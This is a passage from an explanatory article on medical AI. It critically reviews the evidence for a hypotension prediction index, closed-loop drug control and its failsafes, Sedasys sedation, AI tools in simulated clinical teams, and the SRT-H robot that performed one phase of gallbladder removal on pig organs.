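A Dutch trial called PRETREAT tested this without the index. Anaesthetists in the treatment group aimed for a MAP of at least 70, 80 or 90, depending on each patient's predicted risk of low pressure, while the others gave usual care. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, reports that the researchers analysed 3,247 patients. The higher targets reduced the average area below 65 by 60%, from 70.6 to 28.5 mmHg-minutes. Disability six months later was almost the same, averaging 17.7 in the treatment group and 18.2 in the usual-care group on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The researchers had hoped for a five-point difference and stopped the trial early because there was almost no chance of finding one. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After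 Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025).

Disability scores were missing for 29% of the patients in PRETREAT, and most of the patients were fairly healthy. But IMPROVE-multi, a trial of individual pressure targets in major abdominal surgery in the same issue of *JAMA*, didn't show better outcomes either. An older trial, INPRESS (2017), enrolled higher-risk patients and did find less organ damage when anaesthetists set targets relative to each patient's normal pressure. Individual targets may therefore benefit only higher-risk patients.

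Low blood pressure may often be a sign of a sick patient or a difficult operation rather than the cause of later harm. Treatment may also undo some of its own benefit by reducing blood flow. Mean pressure is roughly blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If a vasopressor raises resistance by 20% and flow falls by 10%, pressure rises by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) even though the organs get less blood. A developer who wants to claim that an AI system protects patients therefore needs to measure injuries as well as blood pressure.

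### How selected data inflated the accuracy

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argued in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* that the index has a more basic problem: its developers chose their data in a way that made prediction look much easier than it is.

The developers took readings that were followed by low pressure from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever their value. They took readings that were not followed by low pressure from the middle of half-hour stretches in which the MAP stayed above 75. Every reading below 75 in the data therefore came before an episode of low pressure, although in real operations the MAP often drifts down to 70 and recovers.

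For example, suppose a researcher has 1,000 readings and tests the rule "sound an alarm if the MAP is below 75". The second column of figures leaves out the low readings that were not followed by an episode, as the developers' selection did.

| | All readings | Selected readings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75, then low pressure | 120 | 120 |
| Below 75, no low pressure | 200 | 0 |
| 75 or above, then low pressure | 80 | 80 |
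| 75 or above, no low pressure | 600 | 600 |
| Share of episodes the rule catches | 60% | 60% |
| Share of uneventful readings without an alarm | 75% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 38% | 100% |

Both columns use the same rule, but the selection has removed all its false alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because the developers' published results had the same pattern. At one alarm setting, the index caught more than 60% of episodes with practically no false alarms, which is hard to believe of any forecast.

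Selection of this kind can damage the model as well as its test scores. If low readings always come before an episode in the training data, training does little to make the software use the rest of the pressure wave. A 2025 review, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current MAP had a rank correlation of 0.99. This means the index ranked the readings in almost the same order as the MAP already shown on the monitor.

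### The developers' reply

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) responded with a new analysis of 2,022 patients. This time they took every usable reading and checked whether low blood pressure followed. By the time the paper appeared, five of its 14 authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received money from the company.

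Davies and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reading before an episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. For predictions five minutes ahead, the index scored 0.957 with the old method and 0.923 with the new one. They concluded that the index remains accurate, but the current MAP, used alone as a forecast, scored 0.932.

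They gave several reasons for preferring the index anyway. At a MAP of 75, the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98, so it uses more than the current pressure. They also said that MAP predicts well for the trivial reason that pressure has to pass through 70 on its way to 65, and that heart rate predicts its own future just as well. Finally, only 18% of MAP readings of exactly 72 were followed by low pressure within 15 minutes, so an anaesthetist who treated every one would give many patients drugs they didn't need.

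The first point shows that the index contains extra information, but the AUC suggests that this information adds little to the forecast. The second is true but doesn't help the index much, because a simple forecast is still useful even if its success is easy to explain. The third would be a good argument if the index gave fewer false alarms. Davies and colleagues found a 7.6% net improvement over MAP in how readings were classified, counting misses and false alarms equally. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found no such advantage in 100 patients. Low pressure followed 31.9% of the readings that would have triggered the index's alarm and 32.9% of those that would have triggered a MAP alarm set at 72.

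Rellum and colleagues compared alarms as an anaesthetist would meet them:

| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms followed by low pressure | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (the pop-up) | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85, immediately | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 72, immediately | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75, immediately | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

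Most of the pop-up's large advantage over the plain alarms seems to come from its 40-second delay, which screens out brief dips. When Rellum and colleagues added the same delay to the MAP alarm, the differences largely disappeared. A manufacturer could add a delay to an ordinary monitor at very little cost, but Rellum and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested such an alarm in a prospective trial.

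Critics of the index want its makers to validate it again or rebuild it. Until then, a plain blood pressure alarm set at about 72 mmHg also has the advantage that an anaesthetist knows exactly what it means. The general lesson for buyers of medical AI is to ask how well the software does against the simplest available forecast on the same unselected data.

### From warning to acting

Two and a half minutes isn't much time for an anaesthetist who is also replacing lost blood. Closed-loop control removes the wait by letting a machine adjust the drug. (The company behind the index has an interest in this too. One of the authors of the reply to its critics receives royalties on closed-loop patents licensed to Edwards.)

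A closed-loop system for noradrenaline needs a sensor, a controller and a pump. The arterial line measures the MAP, and the controller subtracts it from a target that the anaesthetist has chosen. If *e* is that difference, a basic controller sets the infusion rate as

rate = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e* d*t*

Suppose the target is 75 mmHg, the MAP is 65 mmHg, *K*ₚ is 0.2 mL an hour per mmHg, and *K*ᵢ is 0.1 mL an hour per mmHg-minute. The first term immediately sets the rate at 2 mL an hour, and the second adds another 1 mL an hour for every minute the gap stays at 10 mmHg. The second term is necessary because the first falls to zero when the pressure reaches the target, and without any drug the pressure would fall again.

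The two constants are hard to choose. Noradrenaline takes time to travel down the tubing and act, so a controller that reacts too quickly will keep adding more before the first dose has worked. The pressure then overshoots, the controller cuts the drug too far, and the pressure swings. Patients also differ in how strongly they respond, so constants that suit one patient may be dangerous for another.

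The system therefore needs a maximum infusion rate and a maximum change in that rate per minute, to limit the harm a wrong reading can do. The second term needs its own cap because, if the tubing kinks, no drug reaches the patient, the pressure stays low and the controller keeps increasing the rate. When a nurse straightens the tube, the patient could get a sudden, dangerous dose.

A controller can also hide a problem by working well. If a patient is bleeding slowly, the controller will raise the noradrenaline dose and hold the pressure at 75, and an anaesthetist who glances at the monitor will see a normal number. The display should therefore show the dose and its trend beside the pressure, and an alarm should sound when the dose keeps climbing. Otherwise the anaesthetist may not learn about the bleeding until the drug reaches its limit.

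### When the signal fails

Arterial lines regularly lose their signal, for example when a nurse takes a blood sample or flushes the tube. Software can easily reject a flat or absurdly high reading, but a plausible wrong reading is much more dangerous. The pressure sensor has to be level with the heart, and if it slips 20 cm lower, it reads about 15 mmHg too high. If the target MAP is 75 mmHg, a patient with a true MAP of 60 then appears to be on target, and the controller does nothing. An ordinary arm cuff that inflates every few minutes would reveal the error, so a closed-loop system should compare the cuff and arterial line readings.

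When the system detects a fault, it has to fall back to a safe state. Which state is safe depends on the drug. The body clears noradrenaline within minutes, so stopping the pump could make the pressure collapse. It is usually safer to hold a steady dose and sound an alarm so that the anaesthetist can take over. That dose should be the one set before the fault began, because the controller may have spent the last minute responding to false readings. The alarm should give the current dose and the last reliable pressure, so that the anaesthetist doesn't have to look for them.

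Propofol, which makes patients sleepy or unconscious, needs different treatment. If a lightly sedated patient is breathing unaided, stopping the drug is the natural fallback, because the patient will wake up. But if a surgical patient has also had a drug that paralyses the muscles, stopping the propofol could leave them awake and unable to move, so a manufacturer can't write one fallback rule for every use. The FDA has issued final guidance on devices with closed-loop control, as Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* noted.

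### Closed-loop control against manual control

Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues randomised 38 patients in a 2021 trial, *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension in Intermediate- and High-risk Surgery*. In one group, a closed-loop system adjusted noradrenaline and software advised on fluids. In the other, clinicians managed both manually with the same goals. Blood pressure was more than 10% below the patient's normal level for a median of 1.2% of the operation in the computer-assisted group and 21.5% in the manual group.

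This is a much clearer difference than most trials of the index have found, which makes sense because a pump controller monitors pressure continuously, whereas an anaesthetist has other jobs. But the trial took place at one hospital, some of the researchers had helped develop the system, and minor complications were not significantly rarer. After PRETREAT, a developer can't assume that steadier pressure means healthier patients. A trial of 38 patients also provides almost no evidence about rare failures, such as a slipped sensor that nobody notices.

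Trials of closed-loop propofol systems, which usually adjust the dose to the brain's electrical activity, have had similar results. The systems generally keep patients within the target range for more of the operation than people do, but there is less evidence that patients recover better.

### Sedasys

The best-known attempt to sell automated sedation was Sedasys, from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon division. It gave propofol to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. A little too much propofol can stop a patient breathing, so in the United States an anaesthesia professional often gives it. Sedasys was meant to let the doctor and nurse doing the examination sedate the patient without an anaesthesia professional at the bedside.

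The machine measured oxygen in the blood, carbon dioxide in the breath, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset, and treated no response as a sign of deep sedation. If the signs were bad, it reduced or stopped the propofol and gave more oxygen. Only a clinician could raise the dose. This was sensible, because a false reading was more likely to leave a patient too awake than too deeply sedated.

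The main trial, *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues, 2011), compared Sedasys with the usual, older sedatives in 1,000 patients. Its main outcome combined how far and how long oxygen fell below a threshold, much like the area measure used for blood pressure. The average was 23.6 %-seconds with Sedasys and 88.0 with the usual sedatives. The trial didn't compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, so it can't show that the machine was as safe.

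An FDA advisory panel supported Sedasys in 2009, but the agency turned it down in 2010. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA approved the machine in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. In 2016 the company stopped selling it, citing poor sales.

The conditions of approval probably contributed to those sales. A clinic that still needed an anaesthesia professional nearby saved less money, and Sedasys could not be used for sicker patients or for the deeper sedation that many doctors preferred. Anaesthetists' organisations had also opposed the machine. None of this is evidence that it was dangerous, and the company did not attribute the withdrawal to injuries.

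The withdrawal also doesn't show that the machine was safe in wide use, because few hospitals ever bought it. The main trial used Sedasys on about 500 patients. Even if none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could have been as high as about 1 in 165.

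## An AI agent in simulated intensive-care teams

A machine like Sedasys has one clinician in charge of it, but in intensive care several doctors and nurses work around the same bed, and a machine's information may reach only the person looking at its screen. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied what teams do with such information. They randomly assigned 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four, and filmed each team as it treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition.

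The AI agent was a ventilator, a machine that breathes for the patient. It measured oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, lung mechanics and muscle activity, and used these measurements to adjust each breath, a form of closed-loop control. It did not speak or suggest diagnoses. Staff who wanted its data had to open tabs on its screen and look for patterns. All the staff had worked with it for at least six months.

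Each team treated one of three cases: a heart attack with an abnormal heart rhythm, multiple injuries with air trapped around a lung, or septic shock. Teams could solve every case without the ventilator's data. Two intensive care specialists scored the diagnosis and treatment against checklists of 29 to 34 items. The researchers then split the teams at the median score into 22 stronger and 23 weaker ones.

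### What separated the stronger teams

An observer recorded 9,850 events of five kinds: asking a colleague for information, consulting the ventilator, reading other equipment, suggesting a new diagnosis, and voicing doubt about what someone else was saying or doing. Stronger and weaker teams did not differ significantly in how often they did any of these, though stronger teams consulted the ventilator slightly less, about 16 times in 20 minutes compared with 19. The teams differed in what they did immediately after these events.

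The table gives a *z* score for how often one behaviour came straight after another. A score of zero means the sequence was as common as it would be if the order were random, and scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

| First behaviour | Next behaviour | Stronger teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | Suggesting a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
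| Consulting the ventilator | Voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | Suggesting a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In stronger teams, people who looked at the ventilator were more likely than chance to follow with a new idea or an objection. In weaker teams neither link was significant. (The paper prints a *p* value of 0.012 beside the score of 1.55, but that score corresponds to about 0.12, so this is probably a misprint.)

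The effects are smaller than the scores suggest. In stronger teams, voiced doubts made up about 8% of all recorded behaviour. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about 11% of these teams' looks at the ventilator were directly followed by a doubt. The corresponding figures for new diagnoses are about 19% overall and 22% after a look at the ventilator.

One group passed the threshold and the other didn't, but this also doesn't establish that the groups differed from each other. Since they were about the same size, dividing the difference between their scores by √2 gives a rough test. The result is 3.0 for doubts and only 1.0 for new diagnoses, so there is good evidence that stronger teams behaved differently with doubts, but weak evidence that they did with new diagnoses. The test also assumes that events within a team were independent, which they weren't.

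Bienefeld and colleagues say that the study can't establish cause. A doctor who already suspects that the diagnosis is wrong may check the ventilator to confirm it and then speak up. The mix of cases could also matter, because a ventilator is much more useful when air is compressing a lung than when the heart's rhythm is the problem. The researchers seem to have pooled the three cases before splitting the teams, so if the lung case was easier to score well on, the case rather than the teamwork could explain the link.

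The analysis counted only the event immediately after each question. Questions tend to come in runs, so a diagnosis that emerged after four questions would count as following only the last one. The negative scores for asking a colleague therefore don't mean that teams should talk less.

### From the screen to the team

For the ventilator's data to help, someone has to look at the right tab, understand the data and say it aloud, and the leader has to take it in. If each step works 80% of the time, the information changes the treatment only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A more accurate ventilator would not help in the other 59% of cases.

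In one recorded exchange, a team member rejected a colleague's suggestion that fluid was squeezing the heart, because the ventilator showed very shallow breaths and the right lung sounded abnormal through a stethoscope. The ventilator's data made the objection more specific, but the team still needed a person to raise it.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that staff may find it easier to object when they can attribute the objection to a machine, since a junior nurse who points to a screen risks less embarrassment than one who offers a personal opinion. This is plausible, but they did not report results by rank, so the study doesn't show that juniors spoke up more. They also warn that staff might come to hide behind the technology and not raise concerns that it doesn't support.

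Once the leader has accepted the AI's advice, a junior who challenges it has to contradict the leader too. The study didn't test this, because nobody made the ventilator give wrong information. The leader's manner probably matters a good deal to whether the junior speaks up. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* describes surgeons whose tone of voice sets the mood of the room, and cites a review that found a leader's communication style can stop others from speaking up.

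### Chatbots in simulated emergencies

Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, tested whether a chatbot that answers questions helps a trauma team. They randomly gave four of eight teams of final-year students in Finland a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini. All eight teams worked through the same 18 tasks, using mannequins and models. Students with the laptops could ask ChatGPT anything at any time but had not been taught how to use it.

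The teams with ChatGPT talked less. Students turned to the laptop or read its answers silently, and often left the decision to ChatGPT without much discussion. Facilitators rated teamwork 5 out of 5 for all four teams without ChatGPT, and 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the four with it. With so few teams, the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.08), and the facilitators could see which teams had the laptop. Decisions took about as long either way, apparently because the teams with ChatGPT spent time reading instead of talking.

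All four ChatGPT teams failed the same three tasks. Two were about fixing a broken shinbone with a metal nail, which some of the other teams also got wrong. The third, more worrying failure was on when surgeons should open the chest after a drain is in place. This is an emergency decision, and all four teams without ChatGPT got it right. Overall, the ChatGPT teams got 83% of the tasks right and the others 93% (P = 0.06).

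The researchers kept no record of the questions and answers, so it isn't certain that ChatGPT caused the errors. If it did, the errors show that giving every team the same software risks them all making the same mistake. The students used a small, free model in Finnish, which probably made its answers less accurate. Current models would presumably get more of the facts right, but better accuracy wouldn't stop people from reading in silence and might encourage them to do so.

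In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experienced specialists in childhood diabetes to lead a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The specialists had a GPT-4 chatbot that was loaded with the treatment guidelines and could do calculations. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability.

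The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but someone had to give it precise, up-to-date measurements, then find the useful part of a wordy answer and check it, when the doctors had the least attention to spare. It also couldn't detect wrong measurements. Monzani and colleagues mention potassium readings from blood samples in which damaged cells have leaked potassium. Such a reading could make a child's dangerously low potassium appear normal, and a chatbot that accepted it would give bad advice even if it followed the guidelines correctly.

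Their report doesn't describe a comparison group or say how well the teams treated the child, so it is evidence about workload, not safety. All the participants had also worked on the Italian guidelines for this condition, so they had little need for a chatbot to explain them. A general emergency doctor working at night might have found it more useful.

An assistant that listens would remove the need to type. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built one for handovers from the operating room to intensive care, which *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes. It transcribes a simulated handover, compares it with a checklist and gives trainees a list of what they left out. A handover is a good place to start because the software can list omissions when the conversation ends. During a resuscitation, an assistant has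 to determine when to speak, because there is no similar point at which to give feedback.

### A missed dose during a resuscitation

Suppose a team is treating an adult whose heart has stopped. Guidelines call for adrenaline every three to five minutes, but an AI assistant that listens to the team and keeps the drug record has logged no dose for six minutes. It could tell the whole room immediately, wait for a pause, or tell only the team leader through an earpiece.

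The assistant may be wrong that a dose was missed. A nurse may have given adrenaline without announcing it, and an instruction to give it would then cause a double dose. It is safer for the assistant to ask, "No adrenaline recorded for six minutes. Has anyone given it?" The question takes only a few seconds, and the nurse can correct the record.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, offer a way to decide whether an interruption is worthwhile. Their AI coach, a successor to the one proposed for heart surgery teams, estimates how well a team would do if its members agreed on the best plan and how well it will do with the plans they seem to have. It interrupts only if the difference exceeds the cost of interrupting by a set margin. For the missed dose, a similar rule would be to speak at once if

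*p* × *h* × *t* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the dose is really missing, *h* is the harm from each minute of delay, *t* is the number of minutes until the next pause and *c* is the harm from interrupting. If *p* is 0.6, *h* is 2, *c* is 1 and the next pause is a minute away, the left side is 1.2 and the assistant should speak. If the pause is only 20 seconds away, the left side is 0.4 and it should wait. (The units are arbitrary, and nobody knows the real values.) If someone is about to inject ten times the right dose, waiting makes the warning useless, and the assistant should speak immediately.

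Seo, Han and colleagues tested the coach online with 60 people, each of whom played two computer games with a robot teammate. In one, a flood rescue, players with the coach saved an average of 6.1 of the 7 victims, compared with 5.3 without it, and the coach interrupted only 2.3 times on average. That supports selective interruption in principle. But the game stopped while the player read the advice, whereas a real patient can keep getting worse while the team listens. The researchers also assigned no penalty to interrupting the rescue.

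**Speaking at once** lets everybody hear the assistant, including the nurse who knows whether the dose went in, but it also distracts the team. *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* links distractions in the operating room to inefficient teamwork and a higher risk of errors, and attributes some distractions to alarms that everyone has to hear. Someone may also talk over the assistant. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) tested voice agents that take medical histories and answer patients' questions, and every model lost clinical content after at least one type of interruption. Resuscitation teams interrupt constantly, so an assistant would need to keep its question open until somebody answered it.

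The team stops chest compressions every two minutes to check the heart's rhythm, but this pause is a bad time for the AI agent to speak, because the team tries to keep the check under ten seconds and everyone is looking at the monitor. Just after compressions restart is probably better, when the leader is giving the next orders anyway.

If the AI waits until the leader has settled on a plan, its reminder may also get less attention. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people under time pressure tended to stick with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision. Those participants weren't medical experts, though, and the paper's own experiment, in which 35 clinicians made timed decisions about injured children, had more encouraging results. A recommendation at the end of each case led to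 more correct decisions than no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and it didn't slow the clinicians down. A summary of the patient's information without a recommendation brought no significant improvement. The clinicians worked alone, so the experiment didn't test how a late recommendation affects a team's conversation.

A pause gives people a chance to speak up. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, a before-after study of structured briefings during operations, staff reported both benefits named in the title. An AI assistant that asked its question during such a briefing might meet less resistance than one that interrupted the team while they were operating.

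**Telling only the leader** disturbs the fewest people, and *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* favours targeted messages for that reason. But the leader is usually the busiest person in the room and may not know whether the nurse gave the dose. If only the leader hears the message, nobody else can correct it. The Swiss teams had the same problem with the ventilator, whose data didn't help the team until someone said it aloud.

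For a missed dose, the best compromise is probably for the agent to ask the leader and the nurse handling the drugs just after compressions restart, and to ask the whole room if nobody answers within, say, 20 seconds. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers could test it in a simulator by randomly assigning teams to different rules and counting late doses, double doses and interrupted orders.

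### Training teams to work with AI

In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that simulation centres should treat AI as a member of the team and train people accordingly. They want instructors to explain the AI's role, scope and known limits before a scenario, expose the team to its errors during it, and discuss afterwards how the team used or ignored its output. They also say staff must learn to ask the AI for information, because people tend to exchange very little with an AI and may never find out what data it has.

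In the briefing, the team would need to learn that the resuscitation assistant registers only drugs that someone has announced. The team could then practise responding when a dose has actually been missed, when a nurse has given a dose without announcing it, and when the assistant stops working without warning. In the debriefing, the instructor could ask who heard the assistant, who checked whether it was right, and whether anyone kept quiet about a doubt.

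The simulated AI should also fail in the way the real one does. Shaikh and Eppich want it to have realistic delays, expressions of uncertainty and faults, because training with a perfectly cooperative AI would teach the wrong lesson. But if it failed in every session, staff would probably learn to ignore it. *Specialised Competencies and Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Care* also recommends using simulation to find failures in the product itself, such as a flood of alarms, before the system goes live.

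These recommendations are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they work. Shaikh and Eppich wrote a position paper, and they say researchers still need to follow trainees into real care to see whether the training carries over. They add that the usual scoring systems for teamwork don't measure whether someone was right to overrule an AI, so a simulation centre might not notice an improvement.

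### Vigilance in the simulator

People may be unusually alert in a simulator because they know an instructor is watching, expect something to go wrong, and have only one patient. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that being observed may have changed how their teams behaved, although the cameras were unobtrusive and the staff were accustomed to being filmed. The doctors who rejected unsafe sepsis advice in simulation had the same reasons to be suspicious.

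Rare errors make this worse. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 messages, only about one in ten sessions with ten messages will contain an error. Instructors therefore have to plant errors, and staff look for them once they know this.

Teams in a simulation are rested and know they are on camera, which is a good reason to distrust reassuring results but a weaker reason to distrust bad ones. If such a team still gives a double dose at an AI assistant's request, a tired team on a busy night is unlikely to do better. Simulation can also compare two designs reasonably well, because both groups are equally aware of the cameras, though the difference in results may change when people are less alert.

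Hospitals can reduce the problem by running unannounced drills on the ward, late in a shift, with long stretches in which the AI is right. They would still need to check the results against real emergencies. If the assistant keeps a drug record, the hospital could also store each message it gave and the time of the next dose. Reviewers could then see how often teams acted on wrong messages that nobody had planted.

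## A robot that performs part of a gallbladder removal on its own

A surgical robot can harm a patient directly, whereas an AI assistant that wrongly reports a missed dose does harm only if somebody acts on the report. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical had a robot clip and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders with no surgeon at the controls. They report in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that it succeeded on all eight gallbladders. Jacobs was probably referring to this robot when he wrote that robotic surgery had reached Level 4, but it did only one phase of the operation, on organs from dead animals.

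In keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon first clears away tissue until two tubes are plainly visible, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The surgeon closes each tube with clips and cuts it, then frees the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out. SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) did only the clipping and cutting, placing three clips on each tube and cutting between them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position.

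Axel Krieger, who leads the work at Johns Hopkins, previously worked on the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews together the cut ends of an intestine. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, an early version operated on a live pig through a large incision, with a lot of human guidance. In 2022, a newer version operated by keyhole surgery on four live pigs. STAR needed marks on the tissue and followed a rigid plan, whereas SRT-H works from ordinary colour video and adapts its movements to each organ.

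### How SRT-H works

In robotics, a policy is a program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. SRT-H has two. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the last five images from the main camera. It names the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and sets a flag if something needs correcting. It also picks one of 18 kinds of correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
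2. If the flag is on, the system passes the correction to the low-level policy. Otherwise, it passes on the task.
3. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the main camera and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.
4. When the robot needs a new clip or a different tool, it pauses and a person supplies it.

Because the instructions are in words, a person can also give them. The surgeon might say "move the left arm a bit to the left" (an example from The Robot Report), and the low-level policy carries out the correction. The researchers also used human corrections to retrain the high-level policy.

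The words also give a supervisor some warning. A surgeon who sees that the robot is about to clip the left tube can object if that is the wrong one. But a separate program makes the movements, so the clip can go in the wrong place even when the instruction is right. The surgeon also can't tell from the instruction how confident the system is.

Both policies learned by imitation. According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without clinical backgrounds gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them, although Krieger has described the robot's training as watching expert surgeons. The assistants steered the robot through more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. To reuse each organ many times, they fitted clips that didn't latch and usually stopped the scissors before cutting. They started some demonstrations from a deliberate mistake, such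 as a misplaced gripper, and showed the robot how to recover.

Recovery matters because errors add up over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 98% of the time and the robot could never correct itself, it would finish the phase only 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷). If it recovered from nine errors in ten, it would finish about 97% of the time.

### The test on eight gallbladders

The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight gallbladders, none of which it had trained on, and nobody had to take over. In videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier mistakenly reaches for both tubes at once and overshoots its target, and the gripper misses the gallbladder. Each time, the high-level policy issues a correction and the robot tries again.

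According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy predicted the right task 97% of the time, set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time and predicted the right correction 70% of the time. With a prediction every three seconds, 97% accuracy means a wrong task about every 100 seconds, so the robot presumably corrected most of these errors or kept working despite them. Such errors are fine while the instruments are clear of tissue, but three seconds may be enough to cause an injury when the scissors are around the wrong tube.

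Kim and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed (an ablation study). They tried it without corrective instructions, without the cameras on the instruments, without the retraining on human corrections, and with one policy instead of two. They report that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from mistakes. This supports the design, but tests on dead tissue can't show whether the robot would recover from a mistake that causes bleeding.

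In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot was about 41% slower but moved its instruments less and more smoothly. The researchers had modified the instruments for this test so that they went through the motions without clipping or cutting. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger said the team ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene. Engineers could presumably speed it up to match a surgeon, but that would leave the supervisor less time to react.

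The setup also made the robot's task easier. In the training organs, people had already cleared the tissue around both tubes, a step that requires much of the difficult judgement. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still. The researchers excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct, and they probably applied the same criteria to the test organs. If the robot succeeded on every normal organ but failed on every abnormal one, it would fail on about 10% of all organs.

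The robot's instructions refer to the left tube, usually the cystic duct, and the right tube, usually the artery. People had chosen and prepared both tubes, so the test couldn't show whether the robot would mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

### What eight successes can show

If the true chance of failure is *f*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *f*)⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives

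*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

So a robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. At 95% confidence, the experiment rules out only failure rates above 31%. (This is a one-sided limit. The more common two-sided interval goes up to 37%.)

Counting tasks instead of gallbladders doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate per gallbladder. Eight runs of 17 tasks make 136 successes, which puts the upper limit at 2.2% per task. But a robot that fails each of the 17 tasks 2.2% of the time would still fail on 31% of gallbladders.

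| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The last row matters because surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 3 operations in 1,000. Showing that a robot does better would take about 1,000 runs with no injuries, or about 1,600 with one. Even a robot with a true injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the surgeons' rate, would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an injury.

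These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failure, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, that the test organs resemble future patients, and that the software stays the same. None of these assumptions is safe here. One laboratory prepared all eight organs in much the same way, whereas many patients who need the operation have scarred or inflamed gallbladders. If the manufacturer updates the software after 900 runs, it has to argue that those runs still count.

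The definition of failure also matters, because the eight runs tested whether the robot could finish, while the 0.3% refers to injuries. A robot may be acceptable if it stops safely and calls the surgeon in one operation out of ten, but not if it cuts the wrong duct that often.

Engineers can learn more from each run by measuring how close it came to failing. For example, if clips land normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and only errors above 3 mm are dangerous, about 0.3% of clips will be dangerous. Researchers could estimate the standard deviation from a few dozen runs. But this only works for failures that are extreme versions of ordinary errors. It can't predict how often a robot will clip the wrong tube, because the robot could place that clip as precisely as any other.

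### Live animals in 2026

An organ on a laboratory bench doesn't bleed when cut or move with a patient's breathing. Kim and colleagues added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot continued to work despite the changed appearance. However, the dye didn't reproduce the continuous flow of blood from a torn artery.

Krieger said in July 2025 that live pigs were the next step, but his laboratory doesn't seem to have published such a test yet. Its newer study, *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), again used tissue outside the body. It addresses one weakness of the earlier work, because the researchers also tested the robot on gallbladders in which the duct and artery had swapped places or people had not fully cleared the surrounding tissue. They found that adding videos of surgery to the training data substantially improved performance on unfamiliar tissue.

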